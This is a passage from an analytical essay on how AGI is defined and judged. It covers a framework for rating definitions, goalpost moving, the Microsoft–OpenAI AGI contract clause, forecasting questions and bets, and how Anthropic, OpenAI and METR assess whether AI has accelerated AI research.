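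The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI. That conclusion is sound, but further tests might show that Astra qualifies. Or they might fill every gap in the evidence and still leave people disagreeing about how many tests a system must pass to count as AGI.

虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Astra hasn't crossed the line, because people would have stopped arguing if it had. Supervaluationism partly supports this argument. A system that qualified on every reasonable definition would leave little to argue about, so the dispute is some evidence that Astra isn't determinately AGI. But it doesn't follow that Astra is determinately not AGI, because a borderline system would cause the same dispute. People with money or reputations at stake might also dispute a clear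 case.

### Rating the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposes evaluating definitions of AGI before using them to judge systems. The framework rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can turn it into a test whose result they would agree on, whether it requires breadth across areas, whether it makes clear if the system must act on its own, whether it specifies the people or other standard for comparison, and whether it will keep the same meaning over time.

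Aguilera Briones groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and uses one example to rate each:

| What the definition counts | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
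| Place on a scale (DeepMind's levels) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Profile of human abilities (the AGI Score) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

The framework gives no total score because Aguilera Briones thinks a single figure would hide the disagreements it is meant to bring out. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who may change it, who decides whether a system has met it, who gains from the verdict, and whether anyone outside can check or appeal that verdict. Under OpenAI's charter, the company wrote the definition, could gain from declaring AGI or from delaying the declaration, and has not assigned anyone to certify that a system meets the definition.

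Aguilera Briones tests the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Someone who defines AGI by performance on chosen tasks can accept this, provided the tasks seem broad enough. Someone who defines it by paid work would need evidence that AI can replace workers. The systems rate as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and neither the profile of human abilities nor the test of efficient learning supports the claim. A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is available or desirable, yields no verdict.

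These verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. For example, the "no" on efficient learning was based on a competition for an earlier ARC benchmark, in which the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason to reconsider that verdict. New data can change a verdict under a fixed definition, but they can't determine which definition to use.

The ratings can't determine which well-specified definition to use. The AGI Score and Chollet's definition have identical ratings, even though the AGI Score rewards a system for the wide range of abilities it already has and Chollet's definition rewards it for learning new ones. A government could use the framework to reject a badly specified definition, but it would still have to decide which of the good ones described what it cared about.

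One author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. They might well differ over the AGI Score, which is rated "high" for testability and for its comparison with people. It leaves a lot to the testers and has little human data, so a second rater could reasonably rate it "partial" on both. The written reasons for each rating would let that rater say exactly where they disagreed.

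### A sharper word for a stated purpose

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used a method he called explication, which replaces a loose concept with a sharper one for a stated purpose rather than searching for what the word really means. In 1950 he wrote that the replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, as well as exact, fruitful and as simple as possible. One of his examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the animals it covered had far more in common.

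For AGI, the right replacement depends on the purpose. Aguilera Briones wants definitions that could settle public claims that AGI has arrived, but also considers definitions for sharing a vocabulary, making forecasts and giving early warning. A definition used for early warning should have a low bar if a false alarm does little harm. A definition that decides who owns something needs a higher bar and a procedure that both sides trust. A system could meet the first bar and fail the second without contradiction.

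A drawback of explication is that the new concept answers a new question. P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that an exact substitute may be irrelevant to someone puzzled by the ordinary idea. With AGI, people may also hear the old word and miss the new definition. Forrester cited learning, collaboration and toolmaking as the basis for its verdict on Astra. Its analysts conceded that the learning they observed lasted only for a session and that the collaboration was still unreliable. But the report's title begins "AGI Has Arrived", and many readers will remember only that.

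Giving the sharper concept its own name would help. A labour ministry could define "office-ready AI" as a system that does the work of at least half of all office occupations, costs less than the staff, and makes serious errors no more often than they do. The ministry would still have to choose which occupations to count and define a serious error, but it would not have to defend those choices against every theory of intelligence.

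### When the goalposts move

People often raise their standards after a machine meets them, as they did with chess. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks we do this so we can still feel special. When GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, the result got little news coverage.

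Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI originally included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most researchers adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind.

In 2023 Shane Legg and Gary Marcus each thought the standard for AGI had moved, but in opposite directions. Legg defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He said some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. Marcus replied that Legg had lowered the bar, and compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator because it was better than the average person at arithmetic. He pointed to his own definition from about 18 months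 earlier, which required flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it.

Legg and Marcus were partly arguing about what the term "AGI" was for. If the question is whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, Legg has the better argument, because a standard that most people fail is a poor test of that. Marcus's calculator example is a good reason to demand more of a machine before relying on it.

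Changing a standard is a correction when the reason for the change is good and doesn't depend on which system has just passed. Critics had complained for decades that a program could pass the Turing test by fooling people, so discounting GPT-4.5's success wasn't an excuse they invented afterward. Leaked answers are another good reason to change a test. But if someone has always accepted a test as proof of intelligence and rejects it right after a machine passes, without finding any fault in it, we should suspect evasion.

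ARC Prize seems to have kept to its original position when it declined to call Astra AGI, though the refusal could look like evasion. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for true AGI, and five months later Astra reached 99.9%. But Live Science quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that they had made clear at the launch that a top score would not be proof. Chollet's claim in April was also more modest than Semafor's headline. He said that rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, and ARC Prize later said much the same about Astra.

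Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the definition behind the AGI Score but judged Astra by his ten tasks, several of which seem to Forrester to require something closer to superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because Marcus and Brundage published the tasks at the end of 2024, long before Astra and the AGI Score. But anyone who endorses two standards can choose between them after seeing the result, so it would be better to say in advance which one counts.

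Organisations that set standards could make honest revisions easier to recognise by publishing the reason for each change, applying the change only to later systems, and keeping the old verdict on record with the old wording. Aguilera Briones's criterion of stability over time requires much the same. If Astra had met a published 2026 standard for AGI and the publisher then raised it, the record should show that Astra met the 2026 version.

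### The Einstein test

According to The News' *New AGI benchmark*, Demis Hassabis suggested in February 2026 training an AI system on knowledge only up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, it would be AGI.

The idea is easy to grasp and sets a very high bar for originality, but it would be hard to carry out. The developers would need a huge collection of text from which they had removed everything written after 1911, including modern introductions to old books and later documents with the wrong date. They would also have much less text than they use for today's models, so the system might fail only because it had too little training data. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, so the system would start with some of his best clues.

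The testers know the answer, so it is hard for them not to help. If they ask for a theory in which gravity bends space and time, they give away the central idea. But if they ask only for "something new about gravity", they may have to read thousands of bad theories. They would also have to decide whether a system passes if it finds the right idea but not the final equations.

A clear success on the test might detect scientific genius, but it would not establish general intelligence. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and a brilliant physics program might be hopeless at negotiating or understanding a joke. A failure would show even less, since almost every human would fail too.

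Currently unsolved problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, avoid much of the difficulty. Their answers can't leak because nobody has them, the system can use everything we know, and in mathematics a computer can check the proof. Such problems are less memorable than the Einstein example and still don't test breadth, but they are practical to use as tests.

### Does the boundary matter?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AGI is not a milestone. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because everyone could see at once that something had changed. They suggest that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should also be obvious when someone has built it. They think no level of ability will produce sudden effects throughout the economy, because firms have to build products and reorganise work around a new technology, which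 can take decades. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

The events of September 2026 support much of this. After Brockman and Huang made their announcements, the useful questions were still which tasks Astra could do, how reliably, and at what price. OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra was AGI before restricting its most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It based the restriction on a much narrower judgment, that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

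Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore generality. Specialised tools take time to spread across occupations partly because someone has to build and sell one for each. One system that could learn most office jobs might spread faster, and a government would want to prepare before that happened. Their forecast of slow effects may be right, but a system's breadth is part of the evidence for or against it.

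A rough boundary can be useful for this kind of preparation. Drivers know to turn on their lights as it gets dark, even though nobody can say exactly when night begins. British law needs a line for headlights, so it sets one by convention at half an hour after sunset.

A minister could treat AGI similarly by publishing a few reasonable definitions in advance. When a system first met one of them, officials could begin inexpensive work such as planning retraining and collecting better data on jobs. They could save costly measures that are hard to reverse until a system met all of them. Officials would then use the grey area to prepare, although people would still argue about which definitions belonged on the list.

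Dangerous abilities would need thresholds separate from the one for AGI. A system might be able to break into a hospital's computers long before it could manage the hospital, so a government that waited for AGI before restricting such systems would act too late.

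## Contracts, bets and forecasts that depend on a definition of AGI

A law requiring headlights from half an hour after sunset works partly because nobody has much to gain by changing the time. When ownership or money depends on whether AGI exists, the people affected have good reason to dispute the threshold, and they have to argue from wording they agreed on years earlier.

Legal theorists divide such wording into rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit. With a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", they leave much of the content for a court to settle after somebody has driven. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

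Suppose the small firm agrees to pay its software supplier a bonus for every month in which the system keeps the books well. A rule, such as "no more than five errors per thousand entries", might cost $10,000 to draft and $100 a month to check. The standard "as well as a bookkeeper with three years' experience" might cost $1,000 to draft and $1,000 a month to apply, because an expert has to read the ledgers. The total costs are equal after ten months, and from then on the rule is cheaper. But under the rule, the supplier would lose the bonus for six trivial slips in a thousand entries and could still earn it after making one ruinous mistake.

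Companies bound by a contract clause about AGI have to guess its meaning every time they invest or negotiate, and Kaplow counts those guesses among the costs. This weighs against a standard, although the fact that the clause would take effect only once seems to favour one.

A detailed standard is still a standard, because the amount of detail is a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard, as Kaplow explained in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). DeepMind's levels have percentiles and a table of examples, but they work as a standard because someone still has to decide what share of tasks counts as "most".

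### What Microsoft would lose

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover it. This exclusion was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) followed the arrangement through seven years of announcements.

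The 2019 contract became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording in OpenAI's charter is almost the same, but it has the plural "systems". A collection of specialised programs might therefore satisfy the charter but not the contract, which seems to require one system. The OECD's numeracy experts had split over the same distinction.

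OpenAI's description of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), gave its board the power to decide: "the board determines when we've attained AGI". But the board belonged to the company that would benefit from deciding that AGI had been attained. Even an impartial board would have struggled to apply the definition, and The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* doubts that anyone could measure a system's performance without putting it to work.

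In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024 and that Willison quotes. This protected Microsoft from losing the technology before it had earned its return. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, or lose money on a very capable general system because it spends so much on computers. Heise online noted that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

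The $100 billion profit threshold was also open to interpretation. According to heise online, a model counts as AGI as soon as it generates the profit. The wording that Willison quotes requires only the *ability* to generate it, which a company might have years before the money arrives, so someone would have to judge a financial forecast. The phrase "only when" also makes the profits a necessary condition but not clearly a sufficient one, so a system that met it might still have to satisfy the older definition.

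By 2025 OpenAI's executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that reaching such a benchmark was possible, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. The clause was already affecting the companies' dealings. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding it because it wanted the clause removed.

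### A panel, then a calendar

Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The companies also reduced what depended on the verdict:

| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of its API (the service through which developers use its models) | at AGI |
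| A share of OpenAI's revenue | when the panel verified AGI |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Rights to use OpenAI's models and products | after 2032, with or without AGI |

The panel kept OpenAI from judging its own claim to have reached AGI, but it could act only after OpenAI had made that claim. OpenAI's announcement leaves out the definition of AGI, the size of the panel, who would appoint it and what would happen if its members disagreed. It also gives three terms different end points. Exclusivity lasted until "AGI", revenue sharing until the panel verified AGI, and certain limits on Microsoft's own attempts to build AGI until someone "declared" it. The full contract may well be clearer. If it wasn't, the companies could have spent months between the declaration and the panel's verdict arguing about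 which terms still applied.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before he agreed to the contract. His remark doesn't contradict the contract, since a term can be useless for research and still determine who gets paid, but AGI was an odd term to base payments on.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they revised the deal again, for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".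 Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively.

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Their reading is very plausible, but they inferred it from a summary of the contract.

The companies' reasons for dropping the clause also have to be inferred. They said they wanted flexibility, certainty and predictability, which is consistent with being tired of depending on a word nobody could define. But the clause may simply have been something to trade, since Microsoft had reportedly wanted for a year to remove it, and in the same deal OpenAI gained the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud companies.

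The April terms are easy to apply because they use fixed dates, but those dates stay the same whatever OpenAI builds. If OpenAI built a system in 2027 that did most of the world's paid work, Microsoft would keep its licence for another five years. The October terms had already removed much of the clause's original purpose by letting Microsoft use models built after AGI. When Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" in September 2026, no payment under the published terms depended on that claim. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether his remark counted as a declaration of AGI.

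### Four tests from 2020

Forecasters can't drop the question so easily, because the arrival of AGI is what they want to predict. One solution is to define it by named tests. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question of this kind in January 2020, and Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* preserves an early wording. A single unified system must be able to:

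- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding sentences
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
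- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

"Unified" means the system can, for instance, explain its answer to an exam problem or describe the game while playing it. A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can do all this. If the result is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later.

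The Winograd test has aged worst, because a pass is now weak evidence of the understanding it was supposed to detect. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the system has to work out what is too big. Its designers wanted questions that a program couldn't answer from statistical patterns in large collections of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistics proved far more successful than anticipated, at least on the existing questions.

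The SAT condition has the opposite fault. If a model is trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so the model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick said that AI had met every requirement of the question except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to do everything. He had a point, though, that the Atari game was the remaining obstacle. Astra's skill at unfamiliar puzzle games doesn't count, because the question names a particular game from 1984.

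Metaculus now runs the question under a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). The tests stayed much the same, but passing them now supports a weaker claim. In late October 2025 the forecasters' estimate was October 2027. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028, although AI had improved a great deal in those nine months. Perhaps the forecasters had become less confident that anyone would run the tests.

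In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny prediction market on Manifold, traders put a 76% chance on a system meeting the criteria of Metaculus's harder AGI question without being something the market's creator would call AGI. The outcome depends on what that one person feels comfortable calling AGI.

### A vote among the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks when a group of people will agree that AGI exists. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. In spring 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that more than 50% of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen.

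The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives panelists a definition to apply. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

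This definition includes the numbers that DeepMind left out. It also fixes human performance as of 2025, so the comparison won't shift as people start working with AI. But "every" is a strict requirement, because the answer stays no if a system falls short in a single occupation. Nobody is likely to test a system in every office job, so the panelists will have to estimate, and they may not all be estimating the same thing. A footnote in the institute's post defines AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. "Top" makes that definition harder to meet, while "vast majority" makes it easier.

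The institute's post contains no procedure for a borderline system. In practice the vote settles such cases, because for the purposes of the question, AGI exists once more than half of the panel says it does. This produces a date without anyone having to decide exactly where the boundary lies, but the date depends on who votes. The post doesn't make clear whether "panelists" includes the members of the public who also take the survey, and many of those voting in 2050 will presumably be people who weren't on the panel in 2026.

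The experts are also partly forecasting their colleagues' judgments. An expert who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2045, but thinks half the panel will refuse to admit it until 2050, should answer 2050. Readers of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discussed a similar difficulty in interpreting LEAP's questions about what panelists will say.

How much panelists differ is clear from their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in those forecasts into two parts, which in terms of variance (a measure of spread) amounts to

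total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts

The first part is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is disagreement among the experts. Each made up about half of the total across all questions. The experts might disagree less about a system that already existed.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, used named tasks and judges together. Their bet, made in December 2024, depends on whether AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

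| Whom the tasks would challenge | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and discuss it; do the same with a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify |

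If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On the stakes alone, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91% (10/11) chance of winning. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

The threshold of eight tasks is harder to reach than it sounds. A system that can do everything in the first two rows has only six, so it needs two of the last four. One of those could be converting proofs, and Astra has already helped with work of that kind, but the other has to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the highest rank. A commenter on the post objected that such tasks go beyond AGI, as Forrester later did. But the tally was always meant as strong evidence of generality, and someone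 can accept that eight tasks would be enough without thinking that a system that can do only seven isn't AGI.

Judges whom both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the bet, with "broad discretion". They may take months and consult anyone they like. They will also settle borderline cases, including how far developers may tailor a system to each task, since ten entirely separate systems would not count. Because Marcus and Brundage wanted to know what was feasible at modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, the judges may have to decide whether a system could have done something nobody had tried. The OECD's numeracy specialists had disagreed over a similar thought experiment.

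Criticism brought the standard for one task closer to a rule. The original wording required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely only on material already in formal libraries, or within a certain number of pages of it. They listed the page limit as "TBA". The AI must convert all 20 papers, so a system that converts 95% of such papers would pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that converts 99% would pass about 82% of the time. The judges have the final say here as well.

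### Both tests and judges, or either

Named tests can still produce clear results after they stop measuring what they were meant to measure, as the Winograd test did. Judges can notice when that happens, but other judges might disagree. People who write these agreements often combine tests with judges, and it matters a great deal whether AGI must satisfy both or only one.

Suppose a set of tests is right 90% of the time and a panel 80% of the time, whether or not the system is AGI, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a system must pass both, one that isn't AGI passes only 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2), but a real AGI passes only 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). If passing either is enough, a real AGI passes 98% of the time and a system that isn't AGI passes 28% of the time. A panel that relies on the test results would make some of the same mistakes, so the two rules would differ less than these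 figures suggest.

Metaculus's harder question, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, resolves on a demonstration, a developer's statement or a committee vote, whichever comes first. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required both that AI had met Metaculus's weaker criteria and that industry experts agreed it had. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered "industry experts" biased.

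The looser arrangement suits a forecaster who wants early warning and can tolerate some false alarms. Microsoft could lose rights to OpenAI's technology over a false alarm, and in October 2025 it got the stricter arrangement, which required both OpenAI's declaration and the panel's agreement. The companies also set a 2030 end date for Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which protected OpenAI in case the panel never agreed.

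## How AI companies judge whether research has been automated

Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have dropped their AGI clause before anyone had to apply it. But AI companies apply a closely related standard to real systems several times a year, when they assess whether AI can do the work of AI researchers.

An AI that could design and train a better AI might set off recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each system builds a more capable successor with little or no human help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that people have treated RSI as a key sign of AGI. RSI isn't the same as AGI, since a system could excel at research without being able to teach a class of seven-year-olds. But researchers have to plan, write code, weigh evidence and decide when to give up on an idea, so a system that did all of this would go a long way toward meeting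 most definitions of AGI. People can also check this standard by looking at whether models have started to improve faster, as they should if AI has taken over research.

### What the policies say

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists abilities that would oblige the company to take extra precautions. In 2025 it had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was "dramatic acceleration", which the policy explained as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but has continued to test for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

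OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version also has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement:

| Threshold | Compared with a worker | Compared with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | |
| Anthropic, higher | | two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI, "High" | has the effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | |
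| OpenAI, "Critical" | is a superhuman research scientist | or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

To apply the standards in the middle column, an assessor has to decide what a researcher's job consists of. The standards in the right column don't require that judgment, but a company can meet them only after the acceleration they are meant to detect has begun. They also differ in strictness. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's higher threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up.

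### From test scores to staff surveys

Anthropic at first used automated tests to rule out the lower threshold. In one test, a model had to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup was equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a special harness. In its system card for Opus 4.6, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. A model that fails such a test probably can't do a researcher's job, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the job includes a lot that the test leaves out.

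Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives another example. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In fifteen months, AI systems went from a success rate of about 20% to saturating the benchmark. The essay concludes that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which controls such evidence, but outsiders share it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also warns that benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and proposes tracking other things, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

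In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who were heavy users of its coding tool about Claude Opus 4.5, and none thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 employees whether the model could become a replacement within three months, given better tools and harnesses. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

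Some of those five had also given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had pictured an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

The follow-up was reasonable, because the OECD's numeracy experts had also disagreed mainly about what they were rating. But Anthropic went back only to the people who said yes, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may have had a harder threshold in mind than the policy's. Anthropic could have explained the threshold to all 16 before they answered, or asked everyone the same follow-up questions.

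A survey two months later was less reassuring. Of 18 staff asked about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also fall after it talked with the respondents. They might have, but a company that expects such conversations to change its staff's answers needs to state in advance how many positive answers would change its own conclusion.

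Staff have also estimated how much more they get done with AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much, gentic.news reports. By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated around twelve times as much, according to The Indian Express.

These figures can't be read as the speed-up of the whole company. Suppose half of the company's progress depends on work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half depends on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run. If f is the share that gets faster and k is how much faster it gets, then

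overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If AI does half of the work (f = 0.5) 12 times as fast (k = 12), the company as a whole works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the company would only double its pace.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

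### Twice as fast as what?

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so models that took different tests can go on the same scale. Anthropic can then compare slopes:

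speed-up = (points gained per year recently) / (points gained per year before)

When the line bent upward with Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the bend to its human researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up by a factor of 1.5 or more in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, but judged that this fell short of a sustained doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a factor of 1.7.

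An outside group, METR, then did the calculation. It worked with Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's overall estimate, which allowed for more than statistical error, was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

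The evidence leaves open whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report alongside the policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed it.

One question is how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so on a simple calculation AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. Anthropic has roughly reached the threshold if it refers to the company's overall pace, but is still some way off if it refers only to AI's contribution.

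The estimated speed-up depends just as much on the baseline. METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's caveat that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much.

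Someone has to choose the index, the baseline, the models to include and how long "sustained" is before applying the "twofold" threshold, even though it looks like a rule in Kaplow's sense. Each choice can change whether the threshold is met.

The policy would be easier to apply if it specified whether a company must act only when it is confident that the pace of progress has doubled, or whenever it cannot rule a doubling out. With a range of 1.3 to 3, the first standard lets the company carry on as before, while the second requires it to act now. OpenAI took the more cautious approach with cybersecurity in August, when it tightened security around Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the critical level. A threshold meant to give warning should work the same way, because progress may have been running at double the pace for a year before anyone is sure of it.

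METR's report also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic's old thresholds were in the right order. The policy treated replacing a junior researcher as the lower threshold and doubling the pace of progress as the higher one. By October 2026 the pace had roughly doubled, yet Anthropic's researchers told METR that they were still using AI mainly as an assistant. A company that waited for AI to replace its researchers before checking for acceleration could have missed it.

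### A percentage made from worded levels

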